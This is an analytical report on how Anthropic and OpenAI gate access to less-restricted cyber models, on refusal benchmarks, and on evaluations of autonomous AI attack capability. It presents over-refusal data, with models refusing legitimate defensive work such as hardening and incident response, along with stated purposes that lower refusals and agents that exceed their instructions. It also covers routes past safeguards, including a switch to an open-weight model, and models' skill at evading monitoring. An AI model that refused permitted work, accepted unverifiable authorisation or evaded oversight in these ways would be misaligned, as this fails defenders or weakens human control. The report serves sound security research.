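| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, detection rules, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, red teaming, exploit and attack-tool development | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
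| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users allowed | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Applicants for Defense Access must prove their identity, describe their security work and accept the programme's terms. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also attest that their accounts have basic protections, because a criminal who stole an approved account would gain its privileges. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require those accounts to use phishing-resistant login.

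Red Team Access requires more evidence. A testing firm can qualify with one strong credential in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one must have been in business for at least a year, employ two testers with offensive-security certificates, and supply recent evidence of its work, such as a client reference. Companies with in-house red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. All organisations at this level must also attest that they run background checks, control the devices staff use, and restrict outgoing network traffic.

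These requirements are lighter than the EU's rules for testing banks, but Anthropic uses them to decide whether an organisation can have a more permissive model at all, whereas the EU rules determine who may attack a particular bank.

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and the networks that move money between banks. Applicants must show that they have permission to test these systems and explain what they can't do under Red Team Access. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that existing Glasswing members will move into this tier.

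Anthropic bans some activities in all three tiers. Its published examples are mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. Apart from denial of service, these are effects or purposes rather than techniques. These bans resemble the limits on professional security tests, which restrict damage but allow most stages of an attack.

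The list is also much shorter than the July list of prohibited uses. It does not mention defence evasion, command and control or exfiltration, all of which a realistic red-team exercise may involve. Anthropic describes the list as incomplete and does not say which July categories apply in each tier, so a red team can't tell from it whether a particular technique is available. But as users prove more about themselves, the limits seem to depend less on the type of technique and more on its effects.

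Stated malicious intent rules out a request in every tier, and users who claim good intent must provide documents that the company can check. The Anthropic system card shows why these checks are needed, reporting that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

Anthropic's approval covers an organisation and the kind of work it does. Anthropic does not need to confirm the owner or address of each system before a test starts. This helps with secret exercises, because a testing firm can gain access without revealing which bank it plans to attack. But an approved tester who enters the wrong address may get the same help as one who enters the right one, unless something else limits which systems the agent can reach.

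By default, Anthropic's tiers cover only work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug bounty research, so a firm that tests clients' systems needs a second approval. It can apply to offer a "managed service", in which its staff use Claude and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed. The firm must explain how the service runs and name a company officer who takes responsibility. The client never prompts the model, so the firm can't pass its privileges to people Anthropic hasn't checked.

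Anthropic also gives some customers the benefit of a stronger model without direct access to it. Its Claude Security product, available to every customer on its Enterprise plan, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest fixes for people to review. The customer receives the suggested fixes but can't direct the model to write an exploit. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that partners would build Mythos 5 into their own defensive tools. A product with a fixed job is easier to control than a general assistant, but it can't meet every need of a team dealing with an unfamiliar attack.

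Wider access could have large benefits. Claims Journal reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software between April and October. At the time of the report, more than 33,000 of the total were critical or high in severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some of them, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. These figures reflect useful work that trusted defenders did with the model and don't measure how much of it a public model could have done.

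### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI divides Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (10 August 2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders, whose work includes reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red is for authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing.

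At launch, the Blue tier gave users GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the separate system-level safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests, though the model itself could still refuse them. The Red tier instead gave users GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer dual-use requests and to perform better on specialised security tasks.

OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system, gaining greater privileges or linking exploits together.

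| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Out of 200 such requests, GPT-5.6 Sol would complete three with the standard safeguards and four with the system-level safeguards removed. The model's own refusals accounted for nearly all the blocking on this test, so an approved customer who wanted help with these tasks needed a differently trained model.

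The test covers only advanced requests, many of them outside Blue's purpose, so it does not show that Blue fails ordinary defenders. The rates also measure how often a model complies, not how well it separates testers from criminals, so a model that helped every criminal who asked would score 100%. At 95%, the model refuses very little of this work, and OpenAI depends heavily on choosing the right customers and monitoring what they do.

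One of OpenAI's examples would be awkward for a category system because a red team and a thief could use the same code. The user asks for a tool that bypasses a Mac's protection for stored passwords and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, small files that can keep a person signed in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, and so did GPT-5.6 Sol, with or without its outer safeguards. ATT&CK would place the tool under Credential Access. Under Anthropic's scheme, it might be high-risk dual use if treated as a way to steal credentials, or prohibited if treated as the main part of a program that steals them.

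OpenAI checks applicants' identities, requires legal attestations and monitors their use. From 1 September it also required individual customers to protect their accounts with hardware security keys. OpenAI says it considers identity, risk, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen the wider security ecosystem. Anthropic's lists of acceptable evidence are more specific, so a small testing firm can better predict whether it will qualify. OpenAI's broader criteria make it easier to accept an unusual applicant, but also make a rejection harder to dispute.

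Daybreak is off by default, so approved users have to switch it on. This is a useful precaution because a security engineer working on a spreadsheet does not need a model with fewer restrictions. An administrator can also limit Daybreak to certain staff.

By late November, what a tier unlocked depended on the model as well. The table summarises the position on OpenAI's help page.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
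|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals after separate approval |

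A defender with only Blue therefore gets no reduction in safeguards on OpenAI's newest general models. The page gives no reason, but the models' abilities are a likely one. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August that OpenAI had delayed Astra after it reached critical hacking ability in safety tests. In October, Anthropic instead offered its newest models in all three tiers, with safeguards that vary by tier. This approach gives a hospital's incident responders a stronger model for defensive work, but it relies more on the safeguards to keep that model from helping with attacks.

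Even an honest customer needs controls on an agent, because the agent could exceed its instructions and damage a system the customer never meant to test. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment, where a model pursues something its users did not intend, as well as from misuse. It advises customers to isolate agents from important systems, specify what the agents may access and enforce those limits in software. It also encourages them to use an automatic reviewer that can stop a dangerous action before it runs.

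### Exclusion and lost access

Defenders have complained about refusals as well as difficulty getting access. Axios reported in August 2026 that many were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledged that security researchers had encountered persistent refusals even from GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model meant for them, and presented GPT-5.6-Cyber as its answer. The rise from 57.3% to 95.0% supports that answer for customers with Red. In a statement published by OpenAI, Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said the newer model took less than a day to finish some tasks that earlier models had failed to finish in weeks of on-and-off attempts. A testimonial from a chosen partner can't show how the model performs for everyone, and the model doesn't help researchers who remain outside the programme.

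Selective access also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that AI companies were gaining the power to decide which defenders could use the best tools. Security firms had previously competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Now two firms with equally good testers may produce different results because one has a stronger model. Anthropic and OpenAI have since widened their programmes, and OpenAI has let firms including Cisco and CrowdStrike build its models into products and services for customers. That spreads the benefits but also gives those firms something to sell that smaller competitors may lack.

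Individuals have the fewest options. In August, OpenAI described both Daybreak tiers as available to approved individuals. By late November, it offered the Red tier only to organisations, although some individuals still had access as an exception. Anthropic also restricts Red Team Access to organisations. Independent researchers can get Defense Access to check a vulnerability for a bug bounty, but they can't get the tier that allows exploit development on their own. Both companies can verify an organisation through public registers and hold it to a contract, but legal status is only a rough guide to skill or honesty.

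Where a company is based may also matter. A European company that wants Specialized Access to test interbank systems has to accept a review involving the US government, even if European regulators require the test. The review brings in officials who may know about threats that Anthropic does not, but a foreign infrastructure operator could reasonably hesitate to describe its most sensitive testing to the US government.

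The companies admit that they misjudge some applicants. In its earlier programme, Anthropic expected to decline some eligible applications and offered an appeal form. Under its new programme, rejected applicants can try again after seven days, and those who fall short of a higher tier can still receive a lower one. These remedies are reasonable for planned work but much less useful to an organisation that first discovers it needs access while an intruder is inside its network, since even the two-day target for Defense Access may be too slow.

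Approved organisations can later lose access. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If a Red Team customer using Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit of 75 users, all its teams there lose the programme's privileges until it is back within the limit. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its developer platform on 1 February 2027, and customers who depend on it must move to a newer model they are approved to use.

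A company needs to be able to withdraw access quickly if it discovers a criminal among its approved users. But a red team halfway through a 12-week test of a bank may look much like a criminal to an automated system. Anthropic requires most customers in its programme to let it retain their data, which gives its staff a record to examine when a system flags an account. The review is fairer to the tester if staff also see the contract, the permitted targets and the dates of the test.

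## Experiments on what models refuse

A company's policy describes what its safeguards are supposed to block. Researchers test what the safeguards block in practice by sending models large numbers of requests and counting how many get help. Some of these experiments count a model's own refusals separately from a safety classifier's blocks, while others combine them.

### CyberSecEval and the first refusal tests

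*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of this kind, which Meta built directly from ATT&CK. Security engineers wrote short phrases that named an attack technique, opened a request or supplied context. The team combined the phrases in every possible way and had a language model vary the results, producing 1,000 requests, 100 for each of ten ATT&CK categories.

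The team sent every request three times to each of seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. Software identified plain refusals, and two further models judged whether the remaining answers would help an attacker. People checked 465 answers by hand and found that 94% of the answers the system had labelled helpful to attackers were labelled correctly, and that the system had identified 84% of all the answers that would help an attacker.

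On average, the models complied with 52% of the requests. They complied least often with requests for evasion and execution, and most often with requests for discovery and reconnaissance. Discovery usually takes place after a break-in, so the results don't simply divide early stages from late ones. Bhatt and colleagues point out that requests to find machines on a network seem more ambiguous. But they also write that models complied less often when a request could have a benign use, which is hard to reconcile with the high compliance for discovery and reconnaissance.

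The test's main weakness was that it counted every helpful answer as a failure, so a model that refused to discuss security at all would have got a perfect score. One of its example requests was for a script that scans a network for vulnerable services, which administrators also need.

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) added a false refusal rate in the second version, *CyberSecEval 2*. This is the share of benign requests that a model refuses because it mistakes them for unsafe ones. They wrote borderline requests that sounded malicious but were harmless, and tested Llama 3, Code Llama, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Average compliance with the attack requests was down to 28% from the first version, although the set of models had changed. The gap between the most and least refused categories had also shrunk, from 34 percentage points to 10.

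Several models wrongly refused fewer than 15% of the borderline requests, but the largest Code Llama model refused 70% of them. That model had come close to the best in the group on the attack requests, so testing those alone would have made it look like one of the safest models available.

### Requests from defenders at work

Meta's team wrote its borderline requests for the test, so they may not resemble what defenders ask under pressure. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, which researchers at the data company Scale AI published in March 2026, uses 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request therefore had a legitimate purpose. The tested models, which were already old when the paper was published, refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and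 Llama 3.3 6.6%.

The researchers chose 11 words that often appear in descriptions of attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload". The models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained one of these words and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72. The researchers call the two groups semantically equivalent, but they are different requests sorted by vocabulary, so the ones with attack words may also have been riskier.

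Attack words cannot explain most of the refusals. The published rates imply that only about 5% of the requests contained any of these words, and that more than 80% of the refusals were of requests without them. The researchers also built statistical predictors of refusal. A predictor that used only the presence of attack words or a claim of permission was barely better than guessing, but one that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning worked well. The models seem to have reacted to a general resemblance to attacks, which is a problem for defenders because their work often resembles an attack.

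The refusal rates by task do not follow the stages of an attack either. The models refused requests about system hardening most often (43.8%), even though hardening isn't an attack technique. It means tightening a computer's settings to make it harder to attack. The models refused 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis.

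Some of these differences may come from how the researchers counted refusals. Their software recorded a refusal if an answer contained any phrase from a list. The list included "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might easily contain. When three of the researchers read 200 answers, they classed 35% as refusals, compared with the software's 50%. The paper therefore treats its rates as upper bounds, but the error could be larger for malware analysis than for log analysis.

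The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned that they had permission or were on a defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers had a language model rewrite these requests without the mention, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the comparison of attack words because the tasks stayed the same. However, the published rates imply only about 135 such requests, so the rewriting changed the outcome for roughly 11 of them.

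Newer models do much better with plain questions. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 150 questions that people had posted on a public security forum. Three experts agreed that 50 of the questions were benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk. The models fully answered almost all the benign questions, including 199 of 200 attempts in one part of the study, and 75.3% of the ambiguous ones.

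The team recorded partial answers separately because a model can give useful advice while leaving out the details an attacker would need. On the high-risk questions, GPT-5.6 Luna often gave partial help, while OpenAI's classifier blocked many of the questions sent to GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of full answers fell to 57.8% when the conversation already contained refusals of the same ambiguous question. A defender who asks again after a mistaken refusal may therefore get less help than one who starts a new conversation.

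### Agents and protected targets

Forum questions usually don't name a target, but an agent has to work on a particular system. Jones and colleagues want to put critical systems, such as those of hospitals, off limits, and they tested whether agents would refuse to attack them. They wrote 29 challenges involving website flaws and ran eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with five trials of each challenge.

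In one test, the agents worked on harmless practice servers that appeared under the web addresses of real organisations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every time, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 explained that the address belonged to a real website, but they had not checked what was on the server.

The results were very different when the researchers added flawed pages to the agents' view of real websites. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had refused to touch any of the practice servers, never refused. GPT-5.2 refused most often, at 62%.

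Jones and colleagues wanted the agents to inspect the site, recognise that it was real and then refuse, which happened in only 18 of 800 runs. That figure slightly understates how well GPT-5.2 did, because most of its refusals came without an inspection and would have protected a hospital just as well. But an agent that refuses without inspecting the site will also turn away a tester who is working on a practice server.

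In a third test, the researchers asked the models only to inspect unmodified real sites and plan a security assessment. GPT-5.2 refused 13% of the time, one weaker model refused 4% of the time, and the other six never refused. The models usually had enough information to tell that a site was real, since most of them usually identified it as real when asked after their first look.

Jones and colleagues attribute the low refusal rate largely to the task, which stopped short of an attack. This is some evidence that models are more lenient about early stages, although the sites and instructions also changed.

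They conclude that refusals depend almost entirely on the user's request and very little on the agent's environment. The preamble test by Linder and colleagues supports this conclusion. Jones and colleagues also found that a claim of permission can make models less likely to refuse.

### Why claimed permission has opposite effects

In the student competition, models refused more often when requests included claims of permission. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. The students used models from 2024, while most of the models Jones and colleagues tested were at least a year newer. *Defensive Refusal Bias* suggests that models may have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them, and later training could have weakened that association. The students also sent single chat messages, whereas Jones and colleagues gave whole tasks to agents, which companies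 train to carry out instructions. Finally, one study counted refusals by matching phrases and the other used AI judges.

Saebo and colleagues found in a single experiment that explaining the purpose of a request can make a model either more or less likely to help. They added a short explanation of the user's purpose to requests about 50 tasks and tested five models. Three hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5 helped with fewer safe requests, dropping from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7% depending on the explanation, and GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky ones. The effect therefore depends partly on the model. Both changes are undesirable, because honest users got less help from Opus 5.5 when they explained their purpose, and users could get more help with risky requests from GPT-5.6 Terra by lying about theirs.

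### One flaw, three phases

Most of these experiments compare requests on different subjects, so it is hard to tell whether the stage of the attack affected refusals. CyberDualEval (November 2026) avoids this problem because each task has three requests about the same software, for an analysis, a proof of concept and an exploit. This makes it the most direct test of whether models refuse more as an attack advances, at least within exploit development.

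The 430 tasks come from four public collections. Vulhub, which packages vulnerable web applications for study, supplied 207, and Exploit-DB, an archive of published exploits, supplied 135. Another 74 came from CyberGym, a set of memory errors in open-source software, and 14 from CyBench, a set of security competition problems. The agent receives the source code in every phase, but gets a description of the flaw only in the proof-of-concept and exploit phases. It starts each phase with no memory of the others.

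The table describes the four danger levels for proofs of concept. Like Irregular's experts, the people who assigned these levels ignored any purpose the user might state.

| Level | What the proof of concept provides | Who could turn it into an attack | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that the flaw is real, such as a crash | An expert exploit developer | 99 |
| 2 | A limited foothold, such as control over a small part of memory | A seasoned vulnerability researcher | 58 |
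| 3 | A clearly dangerous ability, such as access to internal services | An experienced offensive security engineer | 80 |
| 4 | A working attack, or one that needs only trivial changes | A competent engineer or basic operator | 193 |

Saebo and colleagues leave open where refusals should begin. They define five sensitivity policies, numbered 0 to 4. Under each policy, a model should help with proofs of concept up to the level matching the policy's number and refuse those above it. All five policies permit analysis and forbid exploits, and the main results use policy 2.

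The benchmark gives credit both for accepting safe requests and for refusing risky ones, and the score depends heavily on the choice of policy. GPT-6 Astra refused five analysis requests and every request for a proof of concept or an exploit. The table shows the score this behaviour would receive under each policy.

| Policy | Proofs of concept the model should provide | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
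| 0 | None | 0.99 |
| 1 | Level 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Levels 1 and 2 | 0.72 |
| 3 | Levels 1 to 3 | 0.64 |
| 4 | All | 0.49 |

The same answers can therefore look almost perfect or rather poor. The fair description depends on how dangerous a proof of concept a company is willing to give the public. Counting refusals can't determine that limit, although a model that never refused would score zero under every policy.

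### Do refusals follow the danger?

Saebo and colleagues tested seven closed-weight models, which people can use only through a company's service, and three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The last column of the table covers a smaller set of tasks whose results the researchers could automatically check for whether they worked. Risky requests are those for exploits and proofs of concept at levels 3 and 4.

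| Model | Lower-risk proofs of concept refused (levels 1–2) | Higher-risk proofs of concept refused (levels 3–4) | Risky requests that produced a working result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Pro, GLM 5.3 | Almost none | Almost none | 59.3–63.6% |

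The five strictest models refused more once the work went beyond analysis. They refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, but differed greatly in how many analysis requests they accepted. GPT-6 Astra accepted nearly all of them, GPT-5.6 Sol about three quarters and Claude Opus 5.5 about half. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusals increased more gradually. In the 50-task subset, it refused none of the analysis requests, 13 of the proofs of concept and 31 of the exploits.

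On these tasks, OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra produced almost the same decisions as a rule that allows the analysis stage and blocks every later stage, though OpenAI may not have written such a rule. Of the model's 865 refusals, 863 came before the agent had done any work.

Within the proof-of-concept phase, refusals depended little on how dangerous the request was. The five strict models treated a harmless crash and a working attack alike. GPT-5.6 Terra refused higher-risk requests only nine percentage points more often than lower-risk ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused them less often. Claude's safeguards may have reacted to the type of flaw. Typical level 1 examples crash a program by corrupting its memory, while typical level 4 examples insert commands into a web application. A classifier especially sensitive to memory errors would block more of the harmless level 1 cases, but Saebo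 and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The companies' safety classifiers accounted for 5,586 of the closed-weight models' 5,614 refusals, and the models themselves declined only 28 times. CyberDualEval therefore mostly measures how well the classifiers are set. The models might have refused the blocked requests anyway, because a classifier may stop a request before the model has a chance to refuse. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2.0% of advanced requests even without the outer safeguards.

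The researchers also counted it as a refusal when the service switched a request to an older model, such as from Claude Opus 5.5 to Opus 5. The older model might still have answered, so the figures can overstate both how much refusals protect against misuse and how much they inconvenience users.

GPT-5.6 Terra refused about as often when its safeguards had access to the earlier phases of an attack. In one test on the 50-task subset, the agent kept its work from one phase to the next, so a single conversation went from studying a flaw to exploiting it. A person watching the conversation would have had more reason for suspicion by the end. The classifier blocked 35 requests instead of 43, and the model itself refused six instead of one, so total refusals fell slightly, from 44 to 41.

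Saebo and colleagues ran each model only once on each phase, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The danger levels also describe the request, not the model's answer, and two answers to the same request could differ greatly in how much they help an attacker.

### Refusals and harm prevented

CyberDualEval counts refusals and also checks whether some of the results work. The researchers usually ran a proof of concept or exploit against both a vulnerable and a repaired version of the software, and it had to succeed on the first and fail on the second.

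These checks show that counting refusals can overstate how well the safeguards work. Claude Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) before its refusals, and GPT-5.6 Terra about 367,000. In 12 cases, the agent's workspace already contained a working proof of concept or exploit when the block came. All 12 count as refusals, even though a user with access to the workspace would have had what they wanted.

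Even an early refusal may not prevent any harm. The open-weight models produced working results for about six in ten of the risky requests, so an attacker refused by GPT-6 Astra could have taken the same request to one of them. Many of the exploits were already public, including those for the Exploit-DB tasks, so refusing to write another version withholds little from someone who can search for the original. A refusal might matter much more for an unpublished flaw, but the benchmark contains only known ones.

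Refusals may still delay attackers who don't know where else to look, or discourage less determined ones. None of these experiments followed real attackers after a refusal, so they cannot show how many gave up, switched to another model or did the work themselves. Estimates of how much refusals hinder defenders have the same gap. The student competition showed how often models withheld help, but not the consequences for the teams, which may have ranged from a minute's delay to the loss of a server.

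### Practitioners' reports of blocked work

Defenders' own accounts give some idea of these problems but can't show how common they are. The accounts are anecdotes, and people who were blocked have more reason to write about it than people who got the help they wanted.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) reports asking Claude Code in April to look for interesting patterns in the new settings for Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share their code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request as a violation of the company's usage policy. Helton applied to Anthropic's verification programme and was approved for dual-use work a few days later.

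*Project Glasswing* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes the company's use of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had supplied without the extra safeguards on its public models. Even so, the model refused some requests. In one case, it found and confirmed several serious memory bugs, then refused to write an exploit to demonstrate them. This is close to the line that CyberDualEval draws between analysis and exploitation, but the model did not apply it consistently. It refused to examine one project and later agreed to examine the same code after an unrelated change to the project's environment. Cloudflare concluded that such refusals are real but too inconsistent to serve as a complete safety boundary.

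Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the most serious account. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the company's investigation of the July break-in when its staff tried to have AI agents reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work.

Hugging Face's team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The block did not stop the investigation, but Hugging Face is in the business of hosting AI models and had the staff and equipment to run a large one, which a hospital might not have.

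Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to check it before an incident happens. Using such a model also keeps the attacker's data, and any stolen passwords in it, inside the organisation.

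## What AI adds at each stage of an attack

A refusal prevents little harm if the attacker can quickly get the same help from another model. A company might therefore restrict its model where it gives attackers the most uplift, whichever stage of an attack that is. Uplift is what a model adds to a person's ability beyond the tools and models they already have. It determines how much harm a refusal prevents:

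harm prevented = (n₁ × s₁ − n₀ × s₀) × D

Here n is the number of attempted attacks, s is the share that succeed, and D is the average damage per success. Values marked 1 apply if the model helps, and those marked 0 if the attacker has to use the next best alternative. A model can make attacks more likely to succeed or let the attacker attempt more of them. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) calls a gain in skill "capability uplift" and a gain in speed or scale "throughput uplift".

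### Bottlenecks

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger is a sharp drop in the time, money or expertise needed for the demanding stages of an attack. These requirements have largely limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. For instance, an expert can take months to find a zero-day vulnerability.

Rodriguez and colleagues started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and Mandiant's data on real break-ins to find these stages. They drew up seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware, denial of service and zero-day attacks. They compare this collection to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation. They want to track how AI changes the cost of each attack and update the basket as attackers' habits change.

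The team then looked for bottlenecks, the stages attackers find hardest. It used Mandiant's timelines of past attacks and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage. Finally, it matched tests to the bottlenecks. Ideally, each test would measure how much time the model saves, how reliably it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and how easily the user could repeat the work against other targets.

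Suppose the gang attacking the furniture retailer needs two hours to write a convincing email, 200 hours to develop an exploit and 20 hours to find the customer database. A model that writes the email instantly saves about 1% of the work, while one that halves the exploit time saves 45%. If a later model cuts the exploit to ten hours, finding the database becomes the bottleneck. And if the gang can buy an employee's password, it may not need an exploit. The bottleneck depends on the method of attack, which is why the team studied several chains.

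The paper's scores are now out of date, since they come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model. It solved 11 of 50 private challenges. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only 6.25% at exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them do more. However, their results were mostly success rates, which don't measure how much money or time an attacker would save.

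### Current results by skill

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

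Irregular tested the model for OpenAI on 22 short challenges, each limited to one skill. The table combines these results with earlier ones from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and a later comparison from its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Skill | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, earlier report | GPT-5.6 Sol, later report | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation, such as mapping a network and getting past firewalls | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
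| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 92% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion of security and monitoring tools | 54% | 56% | 51% | 52% |

The two sets of figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by up to six percentage points, so small gaps between models mean little. But performance on evasion has hardly changed across three models. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, and since it never failed in the other two areas, both unsolved challenges must have involved evasion.

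Exploitation was among models' weakest skills in the 2025 test and is now among their strongest, while avoiding detection has gone from among the strongest to among the weakest. The tests differ too much to compare their scores directly. Still, a company that had set its restrictions in early 2025 based on what models did best would have focused on the wrong skill.

The results also show that restricting a model "where it adds most" can mean different things. If it means restricting the skill that improved most over the previous model, evasion needs no new restriction. But evasion may now be the attacker's main remaining bottleneck, so a small improvement there could matter more than a large one elsewhere. Anthropic prohibits help with evasion altogether but lets approved testers develop exploits. This is roughly the reverse of a policy based on the scores alone, but it makes sense if the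 aim is to keep evasion hard for attackers.

Longer tests measure whether a model can combine these skills. On Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gain is much larger than the gain in any single skill. It doesn't fit under a single stage label, because the model is planning, recovering from failures and carrying results from one step to the next.

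Irregular also gave the models real software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts did when they let GPT-6 Astra work with up to 64 subordinate agents. It compromised a hardened operating system within 12 hours. After 29 hours, it also broke into a copy of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. What a model adds may therefore depend on how much computing the attacker can afford.

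### Complete attacks on test networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack a whole network by running them on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks. Its best-known range, *The Last Ones*, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that an updated version of Claude Mythos Preview completed this range in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, *Cooling Tower*, in three of ten attempts.

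Both ranges were weakly defended, so AISI built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the latest result, from 1 December. *Zero Energy* is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its security is stronger than that of the earlier ranges, and its designers did not deliberately include a route for an attacker to find. The models started with access to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

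Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation of models, failed every run on the same network.

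The range was still easier than many real targets. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports AISI's caveats that the network was small, had no real users, and had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intruder. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The range therefore could not test whether the models would evade a working security operations centre, which is a serious gap given the evasion scores in Irregular's tests.

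AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Its results show what the models can do alone, but not how much they would help a human attacker. To estimate that uplift, AISI would also need to know what the same attacker could achieve without the models.

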